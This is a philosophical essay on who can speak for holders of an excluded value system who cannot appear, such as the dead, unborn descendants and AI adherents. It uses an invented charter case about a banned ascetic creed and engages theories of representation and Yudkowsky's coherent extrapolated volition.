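# Representing people who cannot appear when their value system is excluded

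## What it means to exclude a value system, and why some of its holders cannot answer

A value system is a set of beliefs about what is good or required, which a person or group lives by or wants to see realised. Religions and political ideologies are value systems, and so are moral theories such as utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the wellbeing they contain. To exclude a value system is to decide that it gets no share, no say or no legal protection in some arrangement, such as a national constitution, a public funding scheme, or a treaty over resources that nobody owns yet. Governments have long made such decisions, and usually someone appears to object.

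Sometimes none of a value system's holders, the people or other beings who hold it, can answer when it is excluded. They may be in hiding or dead, they may not exist yet, or they may exist in a form that no court treats as a person. Whoever speaks for them is a representative, and she faces problems that a lawyer with an ordinary client rarely does. Her clients did not choose her and cannot correct her. A court may refuse to hear her because she lacks standing, the right to bring a challenge. If she loses, it is unclear whether the result binds holders who never took part.

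### Dividing the long-run future

Much of the recent interest in the problem comes from philosophers who ask how people who disagree about what makes a future good should decide the very long-run future, including the use of other galaxies. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this at length in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They doubt that the disagreement will fade. People agree today that health and wealth are good largely because both serve almost any aim, and that agreement may weaken once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it ultimately values. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most of society wants a comfortable, recognisably human utopia, while a small minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The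 majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, had already put numbers on a similar bargain. A digital mind is an AI system that has, or may have, experiences or interests that matter for its own sake, and their paper concerns digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. They call these super-beneficiaries. They compare three policies:

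- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian values resources in proportion to their quantity, so for her C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A, because 0.01% of so vast an economy would still far exceed everything humans own today.

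Suppose the alternative to C is a winner-takes-all contest, that the super-beneficiaries' side wins it with probability *p*, and that each side counts total defeat as worth nothing. The contest is then worth *p* to the utilitarian, who prefers C whenever *p* is below 0.9999, and 1 − *p* to the humans, who prefer C whenever *p* is above 0.1. Both sides therefore do better by compromising whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9999. Shulman and Bostrom add that a split hedges against moral error and reflects the fact that people hold different values.

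Later proposals include more beneficiaries. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that every person could have a claim to at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and that religious values should keep some influence over events. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, describes a cosmos arranged in layers, with everyday values near Earth and stranger ones further out. It estimates that each kind of value could get 99% of what it wants, and puts the likelihood of something like this outcome at about 5%.

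All these schemes assume that a value system has a representative, or at least someone with bargaining power. Tomasik (2013) says so directly in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, as equally matched rivals for control of the future. Fighting gives each side an even chance of 100 or nothing, an expected value of 50. If the welfarists instead remove 60% of suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, each side gets about 60 for certain. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning the fight, so a group with no chance has nothing to trade, however many members it has or will have. Tomasik dislikes this result but sees no way around it.

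A value system can also fail to get a share because other people ban what its holders value. Moorhouse and MacAskill list majority rule among the things that could block trade, along with threats and the concentration of power in a few hands. A majority could ban activities that it does not much value but that a minority values highly. In his forum summary of their essay, MacAskill worries that the very highest goods "just get banned". He compares them to MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised, although a hedonist might count them among the best things money can buy.

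A ban is a different obstacle from a poor bargain. In the galaxy example, the majority does not mind what the utilitarians do far away. But if a majority thinks a practice is evil wherever it happens, moving it far away does not help the minority, and it no longer matters how little the majority would give up by granting them a small share. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people could use AI systems to enforce permanent treaties and constitutions, so a hastily negotiated ban might become impossible to repeal.

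Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that the far future does not need radical new institutions and that markets and democratic government should run it, much as they run rich countries now. Early owners do not keep everything. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Voters can correct bad policies, and democracies can find terms on which people with different values live together. On this view, a wrongly excluded group could buy or vote its way back in, which is a good reason to prefer arrangements that people can revise. But the ability to revise arrangements helps less when the holders of the excluded values can neither buy nor vote. Future people are the clearest example because, as Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy*, they cannot press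 their interests through politics or markets. Goldstein and Salib also accept that liberal institutions would need new, perhaps radically new, designs to include AIs.

### A share, a say and protection

A share is a portion of money, territory or other resources. A say is a part in making or changing the rules. Protection is the law's guarantee that holders may live by their values without punishment or interference. An exclusion can take away any one of these without taking away the others.

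In January 2024, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cut off the far-right party Die Heimat from public money for six years, according to the court's press release *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024). The judges found that the party aimed to undermine or abolish the country's democratic order. As Reuters' *German court cuts funding to radical right party* (2024) stressed, no court had banned the party. Its members could still meet and put their case to the public.

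In the nineteenth century the US federal government pressed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, one of its defining practices, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that ended plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill tell the story to show how outward conformity turns into belief. It also matters for representation, because after a century of prohibition few people may be left who want the practice back, so a lack of objections at that point is weak evidence that the ban wronged nobody.

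When people receive a generous share, it is easy to overlook that they have lost their say. Under policy C, humans would be very rich but a tiny minority, and ordinary democratic principles would give the digital majority control over taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it is harder to stop one side from trampling the other afterwards than to describe a good division. People can also lose their say earlier. Some proposals would have an AI act on what people would want after full reflection. Whoever chooses the "extrapolation base", the beings whose wishes count, thereby decides who takes part.

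An official label can do more damage than its legal form suggests. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1951, three organisations complained that the Attorney General had listed them as Communist without notice or a hearing. According to Justia, a legal information site, the list went to every federal department, and officials used it to judge the loyalty of government employees. The organisations legally kept their property and their right to exist, but Justice Black, in a concurring opinion, called such findings "the practical equivalents of confiscation and death sentences" for any group without extraordinary prestige and influence. These three groups were still able to go to court, but a group that collapses under such a label cannot.

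### An invented case: the ascetic creed

In an invented example, delegates meet to write a charter that divides the far future among value systems. Nearly every value system gets a region of space, a vote on amendments and a promise that nobody will interfere with it. The exception is an ascetic creed whose followers believe that pain a person freely chooses and endures is among the highest goods, and who want to found communities around that belief. The delegates think pain should be abolished, so they give the creed no territory or vote and forbid its practice everywhere.

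Three groups of holders are absent from the meeting. The living adherents come from countries that already ban the creed, and any who travelled to the meeting would risk arrest. The descendants they would have raised in the faith over the coming centuries do not exist yet, and the vote will partly determine whether they ever exist or believe. Some AI systems have also adopted the creed. No court recognises them as persons, and nobody knows whether they feel anything, so it is hard to say what voluntary pain would mean for them.

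The delegates may be entitled to exclude the ascetics and still owe them a hearing first. Many people who favour pluralism would exclude some value systems. For example, *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post on a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen in praise of moral diversity, leaves out Nazis.

### Kinds of absence

The missing ascetics are absent for different reasons, and an arrangement that brings one group into the room can be useless to another.

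The living adherents know what they want but cannot safely say it. The delegates could offer them immunity from arrest, accept anonymous testimony, or let a trusted go-between carry a statement. Appointing someone to decide what the adherents ought to want would be mistaken and insulting, because it treats frightened people as if they could not think. Their absence is also the easiest to cure, since the authorities proposing the exclusion often caused it.

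An amnesty cannot bring in descendants who have not been born. Nobody can consult them or list their names, so someone alive now has to argue for them from guesses about what they will need and believe. The delegates can also leave the charter open for the descendants to challenge later. A time limit on objections would put living adherents at some disadvantage, but it would deny the descendants any chance to object.

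The AI adherents exist, and some may be able to state a view, but the law does not recognise them. It could either recognise them or let a recognised person bring a claim in their name. Recognition would not settle how far to trust what they say. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that designers could build digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it, though it might still be bad. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent protects a mind when someone has engineered that consent. The same doubt applies to an AI system that says it loves hardship, perhaps because its training data were full of ascetic writings.

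Other holders cannot answer because they lack capacity. A believer in a coma is a legal person with rights that a court will enforce, but she cannot form or communicate a view. She needs someone with the authority to act for her, who can be guided by what she said and did before. An infant born into the creed has left no such record. Both may later be able to speak for themselves, which is a reason to avoid irreversible steps.

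Among people who cannot answer, the dead have often left the fullest record. The creed's founder may have written volumes, and her representative, somewhat like an executor, must read them faithfully and apply them to circumstances she never imagined. She can never confirm the reading, even if the charter is reopened later. Bostrom and Shulman find it arguable that people can benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or promoting their values, and very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of whatever humanity receives.

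A person can be absent in several ways, at once or in turn. For example, a banned believer may fall into a coma and then die. A representative who keeps doing what suited her when she was only banned will serve her badly once she is comatose or dead.

### Hearing the other side

Lawyers have an old rule against deciding in someone's absence, known as *audi alteram partem*, or "let the other side be heard". In *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?*, the Australian judge James Edelman (2015) describes it as one of the two rules of procedural fairness, the other being that nobody should be judge in their own cause. In a famous illustration from Dr Bentley's eighteenth-century action against the University of Cambridge, Justice Fortescue observed that even God called on Adam to make his defence before passing sentence.

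Philosophers have extended the rule of hearing both sides from trials to conflicts between values. Philosophy Now's *Sir Stuart Hampshire* describes Hampshire's view that justice lies in institutions where all sides can put their case, rather than in applying principles that would bring harmony to the state. He holds this view because each of us already weighs opposing considerations when we deliberate in private. *‘Audi Alteram Partem’ but Why?* supports the rule but looks for a better foundation in procedural equality. Both accounts assume that the other side is available to speak.

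The most practical reason for the rule is that a body that hears no defence cannot find its own mistakes. In *Osborn v Parole Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013, Mr Osborn had left prison on licence and was back inside the same day, accused of missing his curfew. He said that the prison had released him late so that officials could arrange surveillance, and his lawyers wanted to call witnesses to confirm it. The board refused an oral hearing. Without such witnesses, someone reading a file that records a missed curfew has no reason to ask about the delay. The charter's delegates are in the same position if they believe, for example, that ascetic parents force their children into painful rites. They may be right, but if they are wrong, the people who could tell them so are at home, afraid of arrest.

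Mistakes about value are harder to catch than mistakes of fact. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* reports Bailey and Nguyen's argument that most unusual moral visions are wrong but a few turn out to be real advances, such as the first opposition to slavery. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes "champions", people with power who hold a rare value system and can develop its strongest form. Holders without power may do this badly because they lack resources, fear offending those they depend on, or are not taken seriously.

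The same essay raises a good objection to relying on champions. Some powerful people might tell their AI systems to build the best case for every known value system, which would then supply each system's insights without its holders. The author guesses that between one in ten and one in ten thousand powerful people would do this. If that is right, a large and varied ruling group could discover much of what it had missed. A small or like-minded group might not, and it would also be more likely to write a careless ban. Either way, someone has to want the case built, whereas a duty to hear the other side binds even people who would rather not.

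Fallibility cannot be the whole reason for the rule, because an all-knowing God had nothing to learn from Adam and still heard him before passing sentence. In *Osborn*, the Court of Appeal had justified oral hearings by their usefulness in resolving the issues. The Supreme Court added that a fair procedure pays due respect to the people whose rights are at stake, which Edelman reads as an appeal to the dignity of the individual.

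When a party can appear, one hearing both tests the case for excluding them and shows them respect. When a party is absent, a hearing may do the first without the second. The delegates could hire a brilliant advocate who privately finds the ascetics repellent, and she might expose every error in the case for the ban. It is much less clear that she would show the ascetics any respect, since they did not choose her, could not instruct her and might reject half of what she said in their name.

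## Speaking for people who did not choose you

An advocate whom the ascetics never chose might win their case, but it is doubtful that she represents them. The usual starting point for deciding this is the political theorist Hannah Pitkin's 1967 definition of representation as making present, in some sense, "something which is nevertheless not present literally or in fact". *Enfranchising the future* (González-Ricoy and Rey, 2019) explains that this involves attribution, meaning that what a representative does counts as something the represented people have done. For example, when the US Congress passes a law, we say that the American people have acted.

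Theorists usually apply two tests before they attribute one person's acts to others. Authorisation means that the people gave her the role, for example by electing her. Accountability means that they can question her and remove her if she serves them badly. Zwarthoed (2018) notes in *Political Representation of Future Generations* that citizens ordinarily select a representative, tell her what they want and monitor her conduct. Future people cannot do any of these things.

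The other absent ascetics do little better. The creed's founder may have named someone to carry on her work, but she cannot dismiss that person now. An AI adherent may be able to state a preference, but the law would not treat it as an appointment. The living adherents come closest, because they could hold a secret vote. But the delegates could not check how many people took part, and anyone who complained about the winner would have to come out of hiding.

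If we knew exactly what absent people wanted, we could check a representative's work without asking them. But González-Ricoy and Rey argue that we know less about people's interests the further ahead we look, and that people want different things, both within a generation and across generations. Some theorists therefore turn to interests that all humans share, such as physical needs. Most lists of human needs would include freedom from severe pain, however, so a representative of the ascetics who relied on one would end up arguing for the ban. Other theorists propose an interest in autonomy, which suits the ascetics better. But the philosopher Anja Karnein finds this troublesome, because respecting people's autonomy normally means respecting whatever preferences they have, which we do not know.

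### Delegates, trustees, guardians and advocates

A delegate does what her constituents tell her to do. A trustee uses her own judgement about what is best for them, and Zwarthoed thinks that representatives of future people must be trustees because future people cannot send instructions. Delegates and trustees are both representatives in Pitkin's sense, so if one of them accepts a smaller territory on the ascetics' behalf, the ascetics have accepted it. A guardian looks after the interests of someone who cannot do so, and an advocate argues someone's case. We do not attribute the acts of guardians and advocates to the people they help in the same way. For example, a child has not agreed to an operation just because her guardian has. González-Ricoy and Rey doubt that Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future represents future generations, partly because its job is to promote their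 interests.

Skill and good faith are therefore enough for an advocate for the ascetics, but someone who wants to make a bargain in their name has to explain why her agreement counts as theirs.

### Representatives without an election

Suppose four people offer to speak for the ascetics, though no ascetic has voted for any of them. The first is an exile who still practises the creed and can address the delegates by video from the country that gave her asylum. The second is a defector who grew up in the creed and now supports the ban. The third is a campaigner who has fought such bans for years but does not want to live as an ascetic. The fourth is a scholar who has spent her career studying the creed's texts and communities.

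One alternative to election is what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, in which a legislator represents people who had no part in electing her. A gay legislator may speak for gay people across the country although only one district voted for her. González-Ricoy and Rey extend the idea to people in other times. The legislator may share a characteristic with the absent people, or she may have publicly supported a policy that they would probably welcome. On this account, the exile qualifies through her beliefs and the campaigner through her record. The defector shares the ascetics' upbringing but opposes what they want.

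Shared characteristics can be a weak link over long periods. Supporters of youth quotas in parliament assume that the young have more in common with unborn people than the old do. González-Ricoy and Rey point out that young people may prefer adapting to climate change, which brings benefits soon, to reducing emissions, which brings them much later. The exile may have just as little in common with the ascetics living three centuries from now. Persecution has probably shaped her faith, whereas they might live in peace and disagree bitterly about doctrine.

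Mansbridge also has a reply to the lack of accountability. She contrasts a sanction model, in which constituents monitor a representative and punish her if she strays, with a selection model, in which they take great care to choose someone who already wants what they want. We largely use the selection model to hire judges, university teachers and nannies. Zwarthoed applies it to future people and notes that Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had to have a law degree and an excellent record in environmental work, and could hold no other job or political office. But qualifications are better evidence of competence than of loyalty, and future people cannot dismiss a bad representative as parents can dismiss a bad nanny.

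The philosopher Philip Pettit describes indicative representation, in which someone acts as the people they represent would act in comparable conditions. A jury, for example, takes no instructions from the public, but its verdict indicates what members of the public would decide if they heard the evidence. González-Ricoy and Rey draw out three conditions and apply them to public offices for future generations. The representative needs a clear and limited brief under public scrutiny, independence from elected politicians, and both expertise and the right motivation.

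The scholar is the strongest of the four candidates. She knows how believers reason about new cases and gains nothing if they get a territory. A panel of ordinary ascetics would be more like a jury, but the delegates cannot assemble one while the ascetics are in hiding. The delegates would also have to instruct the scholar to judge by the creed's standards, since Pettit assumes that the represented people largely accept their representative's criteria. If they told her to minimise suffering instead, her expertise would not help the ascetics.

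Pettit's account is also difficult to apply to absent people. *Three Questions on Political Representation* (Chou, 2023) quotes a general definition Pettit gave in 2010, on which one person represents another only with that person's authorisation. By that definition, the scholar could predict the ascetics' choices perfectly and still not represent them.

### When the excluder picks the spokesperson

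Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 theory requires nothing from the people represented. Someone becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts her as standing in for a group to perform some function. The theory covers cases that an electoral one cannot, such as the international community's practice of treating whoever controls a country's military as its representative. Salkin's *Speaking for Others* develops a similar idea, which she calls audience conferral, for people who hold no office. Her examples of informal representatives include Greta Thunberg and a neighbour who speaks at a city council meeting.

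At the charter meeting, the audience is the delegates, who think pain should be abolished, so the defector will probably strike them as the most sensible of the four. If they accept her, then on Rehfeld's account she represents the ascetics. If we also keep Pitkin's idea of attribution, her support for the ban becomes the ascetics' consent to their own exclusion. If the delegates accept nobody, the ascetics have no representative, however many people volunteer. The delegates can accept the defector without malice, because outsiders often assume that the most familiar or articulate member of a small group speaks for all of it.

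Rehfeld can reasonably reply that identifying a representative is different from approving of her. A dictator's ambassador represents the country even though its people never chose the dictator. Likewise, the defector could be the ascetics' representative and a very bad one. But on this reading, the delegates cannot cite their own acceptance of her as evidence that the ascetics had a fair hearing, so they need some other reason to trust her.

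Rehfeld thinks an audience may use whatever rule it likes for recognising representatives, but Karnein argues that the rule must respect background norms about the relationship between the representative and the people she speaks for. Courts that have let people sue for future generations have generally looked for some match between the plaintiffs' aims or interests and those of the unborn. A modest norm for the charter would be that favouring the exclusion cannot be what qualifies someone as a representative. The delegates could also let an independent panel choose the spokesperson. That would help if only the delegates are hostile to the creed, but much less if the panel's members come from a society that finds it just as repugnant.

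### Claims that the absent cannot contest

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, criticises Pitkin for treating the represented as a known quantity. He argues that politicians portray their constituents as hard-working, patriotic or angry, and then offer themselves as the right people to represent them, rather than simply finding out what they want. He concludes that we should study representation as a series of claims that audiences can accept or reject.

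Each claim has five elements. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. The important difference is between the object and the referent. Suppose the campaigner (the maker) presents the exile (the subject) to the delegates (the audience) as speaking for gentle contemplatives who harm nobody. That portrait of the ascetics is the object, and the actual ascetics are the referent. The defector could offer the same audience a portrait of frightened people whose parents trapped them in the creed. On Saward's account, all four candidates can make a claim, but none can ever establish it completely.

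People can check such claims by "reading back" a portrait of themselves and rejecting it. At the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and Saward judges that the vote did not support this portrayal. The unborn ascetics cannot respond, and the living ones could do so only at some risk. The delegates could partly make up for this by recording who gave each description of the ascetics, so that believers who come forward later can correct it.

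Describing other people can harm them even when the speaker means well. The philosopher Linda Alcoff discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed. Alcoff also gives a more sinister example. After Manuel Noriega overturned the 1989 elections in Panama, President Bush announced that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out, and then planned an invasion.

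Saward quotes Alcoff's explanation of the harm, that anyone who speaks for other people helps shape how others see them. If the campaigner wins tolerance for the ascetics by describing them as harmless eccentrics, believers who appear later may get a hearing only while they fit that description, though they may want to say that everyone else is wrong about pain. Unlike Cameron's critics, who could ask her to stop, the absent ascetics cannot object to how the campaigner describes them.

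Some feminist writers concluded from such cases that they should speak only for themselves. But silence has effects too. Alcoff's point covers speaking about others as well as speaking for them, and the delegates are already speaking about the ascetics when they discuss the ban. If the campaigner keeps quiet, people will hear only the delegates' description. Saward adds that even a claim that silences people at first can put them "on the map", because it gives them an identity from which they can later dissent. They can object to a bad description, but if nobody had mentioned them, they would first have to persuade people that they exist.

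I think this is a good reply whenever the exclusion is already under discussion, as it is at the charter meeting. It is weaker if nobody has noticed the group, because a well-meaning speech could then alert the police.

### Private agendas

In her chapter of *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016), Karnein asks whether we can represent future generations at all. Her main objection, as González-Ricoy and Rey report it, is that people who speak for the unborn may find it a convenient way to advance their own agenda while neglecting their duties to people alive now.

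The exile, for example, may hope to govern the ascetics' territory and tell the delegates that future believers will want a strong leader. The campaigner may oppose every law against private conduct and insist that the ascetics would refuse a quiet exemption and prefer a public fight. Neither has to lie, because nobody knows what the descendants will want. They will surely disagree among themselves, so almost any proposal would please some of them. The speaker's claims still carry the moral weight of an enormous constituency that can never contradict her. This may harm living people, for instance if she delays a charter that would have prevented a war.

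Elected politicians have private agendas too, and elections restrain them only imperfectly. The objection is also stronger for some absent parties than for others. A critic can quote the founder's writings against a spokesperson who misrepresents her. Living adherents can denounce a false spokesperson once they are safe, and the prospect may deter her. Neither check protects descendants, who have left no record to quote and will appear only after the charter is in force. The case for limiting a spokesperson's powers is therefore strongest when she speaks for descendants.

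González-Ricoy and Rey suggest a narrow brief and close scrutiny by parliament, auditors, interest groups and the media. They doubt that Israel's former Commissioner for Future Generations fitted this model, because the remit covered every policy area except defence and foreign affairs. A spokesperson told to "protect the ascetics" could defend nearly anything, but if her brief is to argue that consenting adults should be free to practise the creed in a territory of their own, the delegates can tell when she strays from it. They could also hear several spokespeople, who would have good reason to expose one another's motives. Zwarthoed likewise thinks institutions for future people should be open to competing views of what we ought to do for them.

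According to Zwarthoed, Karnein favours a form of surrogate representation for the absent, in which the speaker must show, through her characteristics or the positions she has defended, that she is suited to represent the group.

### Whom would the absent accept?

Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, agree with Saward that a representative ordinarily needs the acceptance of the people she claims to represent. Since future people cannot give it, Byskov and Hyams propose judging her suitability by whether we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of her if they could. They call this the hypothetical acceptance criterion, and they argue that it is better than having no criterion. It resembles the practice in medicine of letting a relative consent to treatment for a patient who cannot, where the relative has to ask what the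 patient would have agreed to.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this sort of reasoning in another context. He argued that if an arrangement is fair, its fairness is the reason to accept it, and saying that I would have agreed adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams stay neutral on this. Readers who side with Dworkin can take their criterion to mean that a representative must aim at fair consideration of future people's interests. Staying neutral works for climate change because the people who suffer from a drought and the officials who assess their interests will usually agree that drought is bad. For the ascetics, the two readings give different answers. The delegates could sincerely believe that a spokesperson who asks them to prevent all pain is giving the ascetics' interests fair consideration, even though the ascetics would never accept her.

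Any candidate can say that future people would approve of her, so Byskov and Hyams derive two more concrete requirements. To speak on climate policy, she must have some experience of living with climate change or the hazards it is expected to worsen, because advisers can supply scientific knowledge but not knowledge of what that is like. She must also be motivated to represent future people fairly. Since candidates may feign concern to gain status or power, Byskov and Hyams prefer to rely on psychological research suggesting that similar experiences elicit empathy and that empathy leads people to help. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change should speak for future generations. This partly answers Karnein, because it is harder to fake having survived floods than to fake concern for future people.

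The exile ranks highest as a representative for the ascetics. But the defector has as much experience of the creed, and that experience has turned her against it. Hardly anyone who has lived through a flood wants more floods, while people who have lived by a value system may come to love it or hate it. So experience alone is a poor guide to who will defend a value system, and the delegates would have to examine the candidates' motives separately.

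One can also doubt that a spokesperson must resemble the people she speaks for. The Clayman Institute's *Philosophy professor critically reflects on (non)descriptive representation* reports a talk in which Salkin asked why those who speak for us should be anything like us. She defines a descriptive representative as someone similarly situated to the represented in at least one respect, such as a shared characteristic. Both the exile and the defector would meet that definition. Requiring resemblance is also a particular problem when a creed is illegal, because the people who most resemble the absent run the greatest risk by appearing. Byskov and Hyams accept that outsiders can be strongly motivated, and worry mainly about how to tell them from impostors. If the campaigner has gone to prison for opposing the ban, the delegates have fairly good evidence that she is sincere.

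Byskov and Hyams consider the objection that people who are suffering now would favour short-term relief, perhaps paid for with debt that later generations must repay. They reply that measures such as reducing inequality help both groups, and that empathy will keep the living from sacrificing their successors. This is less reassuring for the ascetics, because the exile might give up the territory for an immediate amnesty that would help her friends at home a great deal but do little for believers born three centuries later. That is a reason to give the descendants their own spokesperson.

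Another objection is that representatives should be acceptable to present people as well as future ones, so that they balance the interests of both. Byskov and Hyams answer that the institution's design should strike this balance by setting how much power each side's representatives have, and that it should not affect who the representatives are. On this view, the delegates may give the ascetics' spokesperson one vote among hundreds, but they may not choose the defector as spokesperson on the grounds that she already agrees with them.

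## Whether the concern of those present is enough

The delegates might reply that the ascetics need no spokesperson because some people at the meeting already care about them. If the delegates think honestly about what they owe everyone, that concern will shape the charter, and they won't have to choose between the exile and the scholar.

British politicians once defended a narrow electorate in much the same way. Edmund Burke and later Whigs such as Macaulay argued that the few could represent the many well even if the many had no vote, a doctrine called virtual representation. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2014), the philosopher James Mill thought the doctrine a sham that covered up the "sinister interests" of the few. Yet Mill made a similar argument in an 1824 essay, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*. He wrote that a country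 could leave out of the electorate, "without inconvenience", anyone whose interests other people's interests indisputably include. His examples included children and women, though any women who disagreed had no vote.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The clearest modern version of the argument is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He asked what we should do with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, if we knew how to make it pursue whatever goal we chose. His answer, known as CEV, is that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, had characters closer to the ones they wish they had, and had matured together for longer.

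Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, and you know that the diamond is in box B. You help him by handing over box B, since he would ask for it if he knew what you know. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's volition. To extrapolate everyone's volition, the AI would model each person's mind and estimate what they would want if they knew more and had reflected further. It would act only where the results largely agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so 10% of people with a strong, settled wish might outweigh 60% with a weak and muddled one.

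Yudkowsky's extrapolation base is all living humans. This helps the living ascetics a great deal, because they never have to appear and so fear of arrest cannot keep their wishes out. The AI might conclude that they would give up the creed on reflection, but it would start from what they believe now. The creed's dead founder, its unborn descendants and its AI adherents are outside the base, and their wishes count only as far as living people care about them.

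### Who counts, and why

Yudkowsky defends this choice in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the reference website Arbital. He argues that if mammals ought to have a say in Earth's future, people would realise this on reflection, and their extrapolated wishes would give mammals one. If mammals ought not to have a say, a programmer who put them in the base at the start might make the mistake permanent. Yudkowsky also worries that extrapolated mammals might outvote us and choose to rule over other, suffering animals.

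He adds that many people do not care about animals and might think it unfair if programmers built in protection for them. People who do care can use some of their own influence to protect animals. He expects this to work because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

He gives similar answers about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. Many of them may have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's, humans can choose to include them later, and they are not here to protest if we leave them out.

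Excluding the dead is harder to justify, because their wishes are probably much like ours and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the human project. Yudkowsky falls back on the simplicity of a rule that counts only people who are still alive. He adds that the AI can include the physicist Leo Szilard if most people's extrapolated wishes favour it, and that Szilard won't be able to object if they don't.

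Small children and members of uncontacted tribes have no more power over the project than Szilard, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He thinks ignoring the wishes of powerless living people makes someone much more of a "jerk" than ignoring the wishes of the dead. The children and tribe members will also live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence on their behalf, and counting every living human keeps the rule simple.

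These answers amount to an argument with three premises:

- If the absent ought to count, living people would choose to count them after full reflection.
- Counting the absent from the start could make a mistake permanent.
- The absent cannot protest or withdraw their support, so the project can go ahead without them.

Yudkowsky admits that much of this reasoning would also justify a base containing only the people who build the AI. The builders could tell everyone else that if the rest of humanity ought to count, the builders' own extrapolated wishes would include it. They could also say that counting everyone might lock in a mistake, and that other people's wishes might turn out to contain something horrible. He rejects that conclusion, so he must rely mainly on the claim that the absent cannot withdraw support.

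### Would the living include them?

Moret makes a similar objection in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He imagines an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everyone else as much as himself. We would still reject the plan, because he might not, and other people would be harmed. Moret argues that extrapolating only the wishes of living humans puts animals and future digital minds in the same position. The risk to them is probably greater, since people care more about those who resemble themselves, and humans already make huge numbers of farm animals suffer for the sake of taste.

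The history of voting gives him some support. Theorists sometimes say that the interests of people without a vote are "encapsulated" in those of the voters. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, describes how badly this worked in Britain. Before the Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, trusted that people who won their own freedom would help others win theirs. Instead, middle-class people with a vote wanted to keep institutions they had previously been inclined to attack. Goodin finds this unsurprising, because every new voter reduces the power of existing voters.

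A defender of CEV can fairly answer that the new voters of 1832 had not reflected under ideal conditions, and nobody knows how far reflection would have changed them. But Yudkowsky did not assume that reflection makes people generous. In 2004 he wrote that if 80% of humanity fell into one camp, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility".

The charter's delegates have no AI to extrapolate anyone's values, so the ascetics would depend on whatever concern the delegates feel. The online essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* suggests this is normal. Its author expects nobody will ever carry out CEV, because power politics, economics and Darwinian selection determine what happens in the world.

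Sincere concern from those present still gives the absent only limited weight. Suppose 1% of the delegates sympathise with the ascetics and each would use half of her influence on their behalf. The ascetics then get 0.5% of the total influence, whether the creed will one day have a thousand followers or a trillion. Yudkowsky thinks it reasonable that people who want to protect animals should use their own share to do so. Moret replies that if it matters whether animals are in the base, human concern cannot fully substitute for including them.

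### Mistakes that last

Yudkowsky's worry about permanent mistakes depends on exclusion being easier to reverse than inclusion. The base could start with only living humans, who could later vote to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, as he suggested in 2004. If it included animals from the beginning, humans might never be able to remove them. But living humans could also make an exclusion permanent. Yudkowsky considers a selfish majority that rewrites the rules to count only its own members. Even if an exclusion were later corrected, the correction would not help animals that had already suffered and died.

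Moret also disagrees about what to do when we are unsure whether a being deserves consideration. He thinks an action that might harm such a being is worse, other things equal, than one that cannot. He would therefore include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient (able to have good or bad experiences), even though evidence about digital minds is especially hard to interpret.

Such a base could be enormous. According to *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, there are around 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, or roughly 2.5 million for every human. If each ant counted as much as a person, humans would have almost no say. This is a strong objection to equal weights but a weak one to giving ants any weight. Moret distinguishes whose wishes count from how to combine them. Someone would still have to choose the weights, presumably living humans.

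He is less worried than Yudkowsky about strange wishes. He expects that even if some predators' extrapolated wishes were violent, their victims' much stronger wish not to suffer would outweigh them.

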